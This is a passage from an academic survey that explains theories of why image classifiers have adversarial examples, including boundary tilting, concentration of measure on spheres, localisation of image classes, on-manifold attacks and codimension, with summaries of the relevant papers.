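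A tilted boundary can help a classifier fit training images that it would otherwise get wrong. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their half-black and half-white images with static but kept the labels. No classifier can reliably label static, so the lowest possible error rate on new images was 2.5%. They then varied the regularisation, which limits how closely the classifier fits its training set. With suitable regularisation, the support vector machine misclassified 2.2% of the training images, and its boundary tilted by about 3°. Without regularisation, it classified every training image correctly, but its boundary tilted by 87°. It had separated the static images by label using accidental differences in directions where the images varied little.

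This is a special kind of overfitting. The classifier memorises a few difficult images, but the tilt brings the boundary close to nearly all images, including new ones. Training images may be no safer than test images, so the comparisons that count against ordinary overfitting do not rule out this kind.

The same thing happened with MNIST 3s and 7s. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularisation, the tilt rose from about 4° to 83°. The test error was lowest at an intermediate setting and then rose as the training error approached zero. With strong regularisation, the perturbations were visible and resembled the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. With weak regularisation, they were faint and looked like static, much like those that fool deep networks.

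Another of their results fits the overfitting account less well. When they rescaled every pixel to have the same variance before training, the test error fell slightly, to 1.2%, even though the tilt was about 86°. So a steeply tilted boundary can still classify new images accurately. They suggested that a non-linear version of tilting affects deep networks, but they tested only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea with a conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt in directions where the data vary little.

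### Small gaps between scores

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, measured how much accuracy different models lost as the perturbation limit ε increased. For small perturbations, the drop in accuracy was roughly proportional to ε raised to a power between 0.9 and 1.3. This held for linear classifiers, small networks and large networks that classify photographs, and for most of the attacks they tried. It even held on the training set of a network that had memorised MNIST digits with randomly shuffled labels.

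Their explanation starts with the gap between a network's highest and second-highest scores. A small perturbation shrinks this gap by an amount roughly proportional to ε, and the answer changes when the gap reaches zero. Many images have small gaps, and the share with a gap below some small value is roughly proportional to that value. Doubling ε therefore roughly doubles the number of errors.

The evidence from Cubuk and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that these small gaps, rather than depth or high dimension, cause adversarial examples. Almost any smooth distribution of gaps gives an exponent close to 1, whether the model is robust or fragile, and the adversarially trained networks in their study followed the same pattern at small ε. The exponent does not determine how quickly a given perturbation closes the gap, which the linear argument is meant to explain.

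### Controlled tests of several causes

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, changed one suspected cause at a time and attacked the resulting models with the fast gradient sign method.

A test of linearity compared MNIST networks trained with different amounts of weight decay. Stronger weight decay clearly changed the networks' confidence under attack, but the accuracy curves kept crossing, so no setting was consistently more robust. The test is indirect because a function with small weights can be just as linear as one with large weights.

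They also removed the requirement that a network's class probabilities add up to 1. This lowered the network's confidence under attack. Its accuracy fell less under perturbations below about 0.1 but more under larger ones. When they also replaced the final linear layer with units that respond to nearby stored patterns, accuracy under attack was higher. A stronger attack might have removed some of that advantage, since a single gradient step can fail simply because the gradient is misleading.

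The arrangement of the classes had a clearer effect. Li and colleagues built three sets of images, each with 11 classes, and trained the same type of network on each. In the first set, each class consisted of random pixels within a separate band of brightness. The second contained ordinary photographs of different things. The third used a separate collection of photographs, with the unedited images as one class and each of ten editing styles as another. The network trained on the brightness bands was the most robust, and the one trained on the editing styles was the least. Across the three sets, robustness was higher when the distances between classes were larger relative to the distances within them. Robustness fell when Li and colleagues made the brightness bands overlap.

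Adding more classes also made MNIST networks easier to attack, even when the total number of training images stayed at 10,000. Li and colleagues judged from these tests that geometry was a more direct cause than linearity, which mainly made networks more confident in their wrong answers.

### Robust networks can be more linear

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* reports that adversarial training moved the boundary further from CIFAR-10 test images and also made it flatter. This is the opposite of what we would expect if too much linearity made networks fragile, since robust networks should then be less linear. The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

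This contradicts the slogan that networks are "too linear", but not the formula εmn. A linear score can still change slowly, and then an attacker needs a large perturbation. Under the formula, a classifier is fragile only if its weights are large compared with the scores an attacker has to overcome.

Step-by-step records of attacks also show that a more robust network can behave more linearly. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, attacked small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 pictures of clothing. The attack took 20 steps within an L∞ limit of 0.1, each step a quarter of the limit. The standard network usually failed after the first step, as the linear argument predicts, but its gradient changed direction more and more as the attack went on. In a network adversarially trained at the same limit, the gradient stayed well aligned from step to step, a sign of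 more linear behaviour. That network classified 72.98% of the test images correctly under attack, against 0% for the standard one.

Salvatore and colleagues raise a related objection that the linear theory does not easily explain why multi-step attacks work better than single-step ones. If the loss were exactly linear within the perturbation limit, one step would already find the worst perturbation.

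Some research assumes that linearity makes networks vulnerable to the attack. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) describes a way of altering training images so that networks learn a simpler, more linear function. It measures linearity by how much accuracy a network loses under the fast gradient sign attack. Networks trained on the altered images did lose more accuracy, but this isn't independent evidence that linearity causes fragility, because measuring linearity this way already assumes that it does.

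### The direction of the weights

Local linearity explains why one gradient step is often enough to fool a standard network, but not why the network's weights point in a direction that lets an attacker change the answer without changing what the image shows.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, made this exact for a case in which the true rule is linear as well. Let w* be the true weights and w the learned ones. A perturbation leaves the true score unchanged only if it is perpendicular to w*, so the attacker can use only w⊥, the part of w that is perpendicular to w*. With an L2 limit of ε and a boundary through the origin, a successful attack on x exists exactly when

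ε‖w⊥‖ ≥ |w·x|.

Suppose the inputs are normally distributed in all directions and w is about 26° away from w*. If the perturbation can be 1% of an input's typical length, then by their formula attacks succeed on about 10% of inputs with 784 values and 91% of inputs with 150,528. If w points in exactly the same direction as w*, no attacks succeed at either input size, although the classifier is just as linear.

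## Two concentric spheres: does high dimension make adversarial examples unavoidable?

A classifier that matches the true rule exactly need not have adversarial examples, but training rarely produces such a classifier. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied networks that come extremely close to matching the rule. They suspected that in a high-dimensional space even a tiny error rate puts an error near almost every input, whatever the model. They chose an artificial task so they would know the true class of every point and could prove theorems about the data.

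### The task and the first network

The inputs are points in 500 dimensions. Half come from a sphere of radius 1 and half from a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the points are spread evenly over each sphere's surface. The classifier has to predict which sphere a point comes from. It can do this perfectly by checking whether the point's distance from the centre is less than or greater than 1.15.

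Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 50 million points, using each point once. The network made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, modified to rescale the point back onto its own sphere after every step. The attack therefore stays on the data manifold and cannot change the true class.

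Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found an error at an average distance of 0.18. That is small compared with 1.25, the distance between the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere, but less small compared with the gap of 0.3 between the spheres. Even the ideal boundary, halfway across the gap, is only 0.15 from every point, although an attacker has to leave the sphere to reach it.

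With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, but it may have missed some. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) used a search that does not rely on gradients on a similar task, with two classes drawn evenly from separate regions. They found errors near almost every correctly classified point even in 20 dimensions. Some of their networks became robust with enough training data, but going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the amount needed almost a hundredfold, and in 500 dimensions ten million points were not enough.

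### How a nearly perfect network can be wrong in most directions

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, whose neurons square their weighted sums. Its boundary is always an ellipsoid around the centre. With the axes suitably rotated, it assigns a point z to the inner sphere when

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1.

The network is perfect exactly when every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. If a coefficient is above 1, the ellipsoid passes inside the inner sphere along that axis, and if it is below 0.59, the ellipsoid extends beyond the outer sphere.

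When trained on new points throughout, this network learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. When trained on a fixed set of one million points, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were out of range. The paper's text gives 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹.

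Random points almost never expose these faults. On the inner sphere, the squares of the 500 coordinates add up to 1 and each is typically around 1/500, so the weighted sum is close to the plain average of the coefficients, and coefficients that are too large offset those that are too small. An attacker prevents this cancellation by shrinking the point's coordinates along axes with small coefficients and enlarging those along axes with large ones.

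Further training can introduce such faults. Gilmer and colleagues gave one network a perfect boundary and then trained it as usual. The average loss fell, but the loss on the worst points rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors. The average loss depends on how confident the network is about typical points, and a warped ellipsoid can improve that confidence while misclassifying a few extremely rare points.

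### Why almost every point is close to an error

The main theorem in the paper covers every possible classifier for the spheres. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and n the number of dimensions. For error rates of up to a half, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

Here a fraction μ of a normal distribution lies more than Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) standard deviations above the mean. For a 1% error rate, Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is 2.33, so the limit in 500 dimensions is about 0.10.

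To see why, we can pick any point on the sphere as the north pole and measure every other point's height above the equator. Height is a single coordinate, so, as in the two-ball model, it is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045. Nearly all of the sphere's surface is therefore close to the equator, whichever point we pick as the pole.

The errors are as far as possible from the other points when they all lie in a cap around the north pole. To contain 1% of the surface, the cap must extend down to a height of 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.10. A typical point lies near the equator, so it is about 0.10 from the edge of the cap. On a sphere in three dimensions, a cap containing 1% of the surface extends down only to a height of 0.98, and its edge is about 1.27 from the equator.

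The last step uses an isoperimetric inequality, a type of theorem about which shapes have the smallest neighbourhoods for their size. It shows that, among all sets of a given size on the sphere, a cap is on average the farthest from the other points. Arranging the errors in any other way, such as scattering them or placing them in strips, brings them closer. This is an example of concentration of measure, and the argument does not depend on how the classifier makes its decisions.

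Greater robustness therefore requires a much lower error rate. In 500 dimensions, raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data and measured them at several stages of training. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical limit. A network with eight hidden layers and 29 million weights followed nearly the same curve as the simple squaring network.

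On this task, then, a classifier's errors are enough to explain its fragility. But the theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and the squaring network trained on unlimited data made none, so high dimension alone did not make adversarial examples unavoidable even here. The proof also depends on the points being spread evenly over the sphere, an assumption that is hard to make about photographs.

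### Theorems for other kinds of data

Three other papers from 2018 replaced the sphere with more general assumptions.

In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) assume only that the inputs are concentrated. They measure concentration with a function α(b), the largest share of inputs that can lie more than a distance b from a set containing at least half of them. If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), more than half of inputs are within b of a misclassified input.

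To prove this by contradiction, suppose at least half of the inputs are more than b from every error. Because this set contains at least half of the inputs, at most a share α(b) of all inputs can be more than b away from it. The errors make up a larger share than α(b), so at least one error must be within b of the set, which contradicts the assumption. More than half of the inputs are therefore within b of an error. The same property applies to these inputs, so all but a share α(c) of all inputs are within b + c of an error. On the sphere in 500 dimensions, with a 1% error rate, a distance of about 0.10 is enough to reach an error from half of the points, and another 0.10 is enough for 99% of them.

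The theorem covers many standard distributions. For example, if the n input values are independent, an attacker typically needs to change only on the order of √n of them. Photographs don't meet this condition, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, assume that each class has a limited density, so that it cannot crowd too heavily into any part of the space. For images in the cube of all possible pixel values, let U be the highest density of a class, on a scale where an even spread over the cube has density 1. Consider a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. The share of its images that the classifier already gets wrong, or that have an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, is at least

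1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

This version includes Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' correction to the exponent in the published statement. If the class is evenly spread, U = 1, and a perturbation of length 1 reaches more than 99% of images in any number of dimensions. That is short compared with the distance between two random CIFAR-10-sized images, which is about 22.6.

The result weakens quickly when a class is less spread out. Suppose each of the 3,072 pixel values could vary over only half its range. The class would then fill at most 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 26, more than the distance between two random images. The result also gives almost no information about small L∞ limits on the cube.

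Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator makes each image from a list of d random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. A small change in the numbers causes only a small change in the image. Let L be the most that the image can move for each unit of movement in the numbers. If no class contains more than half of the images, any classifier changes its answer within a distance of 2L on more than 80% of them. If we scale the images so that their average length matches that of the random lists, a typical image has a length of about √d, and 2L is small compared with this when the generator is smooth and d is large.

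Fawzi and colleagues also prove that some perturbations transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the images, the share of images with a perturbation that fools both is at least the share the first theorem guarantees for a single classifier, minus 2δ. Two accurate classifiers rarely disagree, so they must share many perturbations, even if they are otherwise completely different. The theorem does not show that an attack on one network would find a shared perturbation.

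The papers define a successful attack differently. Mahloujifar and colleagues require the classifier to be wrong about the perturbed input. The other two papers count any change in the classifier's answer, even if the perturbed image really belongs to the new class. Their theorems can therefore apply to perfect classifiers, and the changes they describe are not always mistakes.

### Errors in random noise

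Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied this geometry to photographs without assuming anything about how photographs are distributed. They added Gaussian noise to each image, so they knew the exact distribution of the noisy copies.

Suppose first that the boundary near an image is flat. Noise with standard deviation σ moves the image towards the boundary by a normally distributed amount, also with standard deviation σ. If a share μ of noisy copies cross the boundary, its distance from the original image is

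d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise, σ√n, grows with the number of dimensions n, while this distance does not. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. In three dimensions, the noise would have a length of only about 0.17, and the nearest error would be farther away than a typical noisy copy.

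Ford and colleagues tested this on networks for CIFAR-10 and for larger photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then compared the formula's predicted distance to the nearest error with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent could find. The two distances were close for most images. The prediction was least accurate for an adversarially trained network, whose errors were farther away than predicted. Training with noise and adversarial training both increased the noise level that the networks could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error.

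They concluded that adversarial examples are about as close to the original images as we should expect from how often networks fail in noise, so a strangely shaped boundary isn't needed to explain them. But this only links errors in noise to adversarial examples, without explaining why either occurs. The formula also shows how demanding robustness is. To keep a flat boundary 0.5 away from an image, a common L2 limit, a network can misclassify at most 1% of noisy copies of that image at a noise level of 0.215, more than a fifth of the brightness range.

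A related result holds for any classifier, even if its boundary is not flat. If a share μ of noisy copies are errors, and μ is less than a half, at least half of all noisy copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian noise, and a flat boundary keeps errors as far away as the inequality allows. The five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to this limit. However, the guarantee applies only to noisy copies, and the original image could in principle be farther from any error.

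The random noise that Sutton and colleagues tried seldom caused errors, largely because it was shorter relative to the attack. By the flat-boundary formula, noise 24 times as long as the shortest attack on a CIFAR-10 image causes an error once in 100 tries, but noise 10 times as long as that attack causes one less than once in 60 million.

### How concentrated are real images?

Gilmer and colleagues checked whether their theorem could hold for MNIST digits by looking for a counterexample, a set that contains 1% of the digits but is far from most of the others. Unlike points on a sphere, digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so the researchers chose the 1% of digits at one extreme of the direction of greatest variation. The average L2 distance from a test digit to this set was 6.59.

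An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. An adversarially trained network with an error rate of 1.4% had an estimated distance of 5.0, though a better attack might find closer errors. So ordinary networks are much more fragile on MNIST than their error rates require. The adversarially trained network was more robust despite making more errors, which could not happen if every network were already at a limit like the one for the spheres.

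In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of check into a general method. They choose a minimum error rate, such as 1%, and search for a set that contains at least that share of the images and has as few other images as possible within the perturbation limit of the set. If they find a set with few other images that close, concentration does not force a classifier with that error rate to be fragile.

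They cannot search every possible set, so they search families of simple shapes. For L∞ perturbations, each candidate is everything outside a collection of boxes. They prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of images and the complexity of the shapes grow together at suitable rates. In most settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best models' robust error was far above the minimum that concentration implies. Some other cause must account for the difference, at least for networks of that time.

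*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) later refined the search by using half-spaces, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The best set may still be a very unlikely place for a classifier to make its errors, so *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) added a constraint on how uncertain the labels in the set must be. Even then, finding a suitable set does not show that any training method can produce a classifier whose errors lie there.

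The generator theorem also leaves a gap between its limit and measured robustness. Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with 100 random inputs on CIFAR-10 and calculated that, for any classifier, perturbations of at most 10% of a typical image's length can change the answer on a quarter of the generated images. The measured figure was about 0.02% for standard networks and 0.2% for an adversarially trained network, so the limit would allow a network 50 times as robust as the adversarially trained one. Part of this gap may come from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness, which makes the limit too high.

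### Classes confined to small regions

All of these impossibility results assume that the data is spread out. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that real images of a class may be a tiny fraction of the inputs that a network assigns to it. A random input in the network's "cat" region is probably near the edge of that region, but photographs of cats might all be near the middle. In that case, the volume argument would not explain why photographs are vulnerable.

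Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove conditions under which a robust classifier can exist. They call a class "concentrated" if nearly all of its examples lie in a region of very small volume. This is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' term, "localised", is clearer.

Their first theorem shows that a classifier can be robust only if the data are localised, meaning that at least one class has nearly all of its examples in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. For an example to be safe from perturbations of length ε, it must be at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. In high dimensions, hardly any of a region's volume is that far inside. In 3,072 dimensions, for example, shrinking a ball's radius from 1 to 0.9 leaves less than one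 part in 10¹⁴⁰ of its volume.

Localisation alone is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same small region. The second theorem therefore also requires the classes to be separated. If each class has its own small region and few examples of any class lie within 2ε of another class's region, a classifier exists that resists nearly all perturbations of length ε. It assigns everything within ε of a region to that region's class, and the gap of 2ε keeps the enlarged regions from overlapping. The concentric spheres meet this condition because a sphere's surface has no volume in the surrounding space and the gap of 0.3 between the spheres allows perturbations of up to 0.15.

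Pal and colleagues also construct a case on a single sphere where the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues does not apply, because the theorem assumes a limited density. One class clusters within a distance of 0.1 of a pole, and its density rises without limit towards the pole. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. Nearly all of this second class is close to the equator, so a plane just outside the cluster separates the two classes robustly. The construction proves only that a robust classifier exists, and in general it gives no way to find one by training.

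### Dimension or data?

Shafahi and colleagues argue that the distribution of images matters more than the number of pixels. They enlarge MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They prove that the best possible classifier for the enlarged digits is exactly as robust as the best one for the originals if the allowed L2 perturbation is b times as large. Each image's L2 norm also grows by a factor of b, so the perturbation stays the same size relative to the image.

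Standard networks nevertheless became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, so their training was at fault. Adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts, and the perturbation they could tolerate doubled each time the image's side length doubled. Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 images (3,072 values). The CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute at least part of this difference to photographs being less localised than digits, because photographs vary in more complicated ways.

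In a 2026 study, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested localisation on photographs of seeds and food and on AI-generated pictures. For each class, they found the smallest box that contained all the images and had its sides along the main directions in which the images vary. For seed pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, the box for the average class had a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷, compared with 1 for the whole cube. The volume shrank faster than exponentially as the number of pixels grew.

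With volumes this small, the bound by Shafahi and colleagues does not guarantee that adversarial examples exist within the reach of realistic attacks. For the seed pictures, it would apply only if the root-mean-square change reached about half the brightness range, whereas typical attacks in the study changed pixel values by 1% of the range or less. The volumes are rough estimates. Measuring a box in so many dimensions requires more images than the collections contain, so the researchers added flipped, rotated, cropped and otherwise altered copies of the originals.

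Larger images were still easier to attack, even though the theorem no longer applied. At each image size, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues picked the most robust of 16 models and measured the mean squared change needed for 90% of attacks to succeed. As images grew from 64 to 400 pixels per side, the change needed fell about 6-fold for food photographs and more than 20-fold for AI-generated pictures, where the task was to identify the program that made each picture.

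Localisation means that the impossibility theorems do not rule out a robust classifier for these images, but it does not show that one exists. A robust classifier would also require the classes to be far enough apart, which the study describes as too difficult to test on real images. The trend with image size also does not show that high dimension makes every possible classifier fragile, since 16 models are a small sample of possible classifiers.

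### Human vision as a counterexample

If human vision counts as a classifier, its robustness appears to make it an exception to any theorem about all classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if a smooth generator with many random inputs could produce natural images, small perturbations would have to fool people too, so if people are robust, natural images cannot have that kind of distribution. Their CIFAR-10 generator does not force a choice between these conclusions, because a perturbation with 10% of an image's length might well be large enough to affect people.

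The comparison is slightly circular because researchers usually decide the true class of a photograph by asking people, so a person who looks carefully has an error rate near zero almost by definition. Theorems that start from a classifier's error rate therefore imply little in that case. Theorems about any change of answer still apply if their assumptions about the data hold.

Experiments have shown that adversarial perturbations can also influence people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed perturbations to fool a group of vision networks and then showed the images to people for less than a tenth of a second. Participants had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog, and the perturbations made them more likely to choose the class that the attack targeted. Flipping the perturbation upside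 down before adding it to the image, as a control, did not have the same effect. The pixel changes were as large as 32 brightness levels out of 255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and the short viewing time gave people little chance to correct a first impression.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, 2023) removed the time limit and used smaller changes. They showed people two altered versions of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even when the photograph showed something else. People chose the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

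These results suggest that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same patterns, but the effect on people is much weaker. A person who picks one of two nearly identical pictures of a vase as slightly more cat-like still sees a vase, whereas a standard network under attack may classify it as a cat with high confidence.

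## Where adversarial examples lie relative to real images

On the concentric spheres, attacks that stayed on the data manifold still found errors close to the original points. Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so staying on it rules out only one direction of movement. Photographs may behave differently because they probably vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, which leaves thousands of directions that lead off the manifold. Nobody knows the exact shape of the manifold of photographs, so researchers have mostly worked with images generated by a known program or with approximations of the manifold.

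### Measuring the distance to the manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset called FONTS from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter at random and draws it as a 28-by-28-pixel image. Six numbers describe these changes, so the manifold of images of one letter in one typeface has six dimensions. They also used EMNIST (a larger version of MNIST), Fashion-MNIST and photographs of faces.

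An adversarial letter's distance from the manifold is its L2 distance from the most similar image the program can produce with the same letter and typeface, found by searching over the six numbers. EMNIST has no such program, so a flat surface through each image and its 50 nearest neighbours approximates the manifold near that image.

They then ran projected gradient descent with an L∞ limit of 0.3. In both collections, an adversarial example was about as far from the manifold as from the original image. On FONTS, the closest point on the manifold was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved nearly at right angles to the manifold. Stutz and colleagues' explanation is that if a well-trained network has a low loss everywhere on the manifold near an image, moving along the manifold does not raise the loss, so the gradient has to point away from the manifold.

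The right angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random perturbation would also be nearly perpendicular to a surface with so few dimensions. If the surface has six dimensions out of 784, a random perturbation would typically end 99.6% of its own length away from it. With 50 dimensions, the figure is 96.8%. The measurements show that attacks change images little along the directions in which real images vary, but not that they change them less along those directions than random perturbations would.

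### Attacks that stay on the manifold

Forcing an attack to stay on the manifold is a better test. For FONTS, Stutz and colleagues could change the numbers that the program uses to draw a letter. For the other collections, they trained a generator for each class, which turns a short list of numbers into an image, and an encoder that does the reverse. If z is the list for the original image and dec is the generator, the attack looks for the change ζ that solves

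maximise L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3.

Each generator produces images of only one class, so the true class should stay the same. The attack found errors, but they were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. It also changed the images in meaningful ways, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and tested them against both on-manifold and ordinary attacks. With more training images, the networks made fewer errors on the test set and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. The link between test errors and the success of on-manifold attacks was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were less realistic.

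An L∞ limit of 0.3 is large, so ordinary attacks might succeed too often for any improvement to show. But on the photographs of faces, Stutz and colleagues also measured the average perturbation size and reached the same conclusion.

On-manifold and ordinary adversarial examples involve two different meanings of generalisation. An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that the source of the data could have produced, so it is a normal test error that an attacker has searched for. Better generalisation in the usual sense removes such errors. Ordinary adversarial examples lie where the source produces no images, and a network can get much better at classifying new images without becoming harder to attack there.

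Training with on-manifold adversarial examples improved test accuracy, especially when there were few training images. But a network trained with ordinary adversarial examples needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much FONTS data to match the accuracy of standard training.

### A task with exact labels

A learned generator can produce unrealistic images or change the true class by accident. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) avoids both problems with a task in which a network decides whether a curve crosses itself. A program turns random numbers into 100 points on a curve and draws them as a 60-by-60 image. The image has 3,600 pixels, but it depends only on the 200 coordinates of the points, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions. The program can also work out the correct label of any curve, including one an attacker has altered.

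A network trained on 66 million images, each used once, classified 98.75% of new images correctly. A network given the same amount of training on about 33,000 images classified 89.35% correctly.

The on-manifold attack changed the random numbers used to generate each curve and recalculated the label. Of the nine sizes of change tested, the most effective reduced accuracy only to 94.8%. Larger changes often altered the correct answer or made the curve easier to classify. The attack was not designed to preserve the correct answer, so a better one might find more errors.

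An ordinary attack on the pixels reduced accuracy to 12.86% with an L2 limit of 0.15. A change of that size, spread evenly across the image, would alter each pixel by less than one brightness level out of 255.

The errors also differed in how difficult the images were. Kindermans and Staats estimated how much they had to change each curve's random numbers before its correct label changed. The smallest change they tried was enough for about 53% of the network's ordinary test errors, compared with 6% of all images. These were difficult cases, such as curves that only just crossed themselves. The on-manifold attack also tended to find difficult cases. The pixel attack worked on both easy and difficult curves, so many of its errors were obvious to a person.

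If the network fails because training never covers the space around the manifold, adding examples from that space should help. Kindermans and Staats added Gaussian noise with a typical length of 4.8, 32 times the limit for the pixel attack, to the training images. Accuracy under that attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and most of the remaining errors were on difficult curves.

This is strong evidence for the off-manifold explanation on this task, but noise training gets harder as the number of pixels grows. On 120-by-120 images, it gave 88.52% accuracy under an attack with the same change per pixel. Kindermans and Staats point out that noise training has worked much less well on photographs, for which there are fewer training images and less certain labels.

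### Room to move off the manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that the key factor is codimension, the dimension of the input space minus that of the data manifold. A circle has one dimension, so its codimension is 1 on a sheet of paper and 499 in a 500-dimensional space.

A classifier is accurate if it is right on the manifold, but to resist every perturbation of length up to ε, it must be right at every point within ε of the manifold. These points form a tube that has as many dimensions as the input space, even when the manifold has far fewer.

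Covering the tube can take far more training examples than covering the manifold. Suppose the manifold is a flat square with sides of length 20. A grid of 225 examples can put every point of the square within distance 1 of an example. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound implies that covering the tube of radius 1 takes at least 200d/π balls of radius 1, where d is the number of input dimensions. That is about 190 balls in three dimensions and 32,000 in 500. In 500 dimensions, adversarial training on balls around a few hundred examples therefore leaves most of the tube uncovered.

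One experiment tested the effect of codimension on two concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3. Networks trained on 1,000 points from each circle became steadily easier to attack as the number of dimensions in the surrounding space increased, although the circles and the gap between them stayed the same.

They also measured the angle between each perturbation and the closest direction perpendicular to the circle. The last column below gives the calculated chance that a random direction would be within 10° of perpendicular.

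| Codimension | Attacks within 10° | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At low codimension, the attacks are clearly more perpendicular than random directions. However, the perpendicular directions include the straight line to the other circle, which is also the best direction for attacking an ideal classifier. At a codimension of 500, the attacks are slightly less perpendicular than random directions. The angles therefore add little to the main finding that the networks became more fragile.

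High codimension does not make every classifier fragile. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. If an attacker moves a point straight out of the plane of the two circles, the point gets farther from every training example, but the same example remains closest. At every codimension tested, this classifier correctly labelled almost all the adversarial examples made for the networks.

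Those attacks did not target the nearest-neighbour classifier, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove a condition under which it resists any attack of a given size. Let r be half the smallest distance between the classes. The classifier resists all perturbations of length ε < r if every point on the manifold is within 2(r − ε) of a training example from its own class. On MNIST, an attack designed for nearest neighbours did succeed, but the altered digits began to look like the class the classifier chose.

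An attacker can move an image off the data manifold in as many independent directions as the manifold's codimension, but whether the classifier makes errors there depends on how it extends its rule beyond the data.

### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues propose the dimpled manifold model to explain how standard networks extend their rule. In this model, the decision boundary lies almost flat along the manifold, passing just below the images of one class and just above those of the other, like a metal sheet with shallow dimples. This differs from the common picture of the boundary as a wall between two groups of images, with cats on one side and guacamole on the other.

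Training produces this shape in two phases. The boundary starts in a random position and may pass well above a region that contains both classes. The images of one class are then on the wrong side, and each training step pulls the boundary down towards them. Where the boundary starts below the manifold, training pulls it up. Shamir and colleagues call this the clinging phase. In the slower dimpling phase that follows, training bends the boundary slightly around images that are still on the wrong side.

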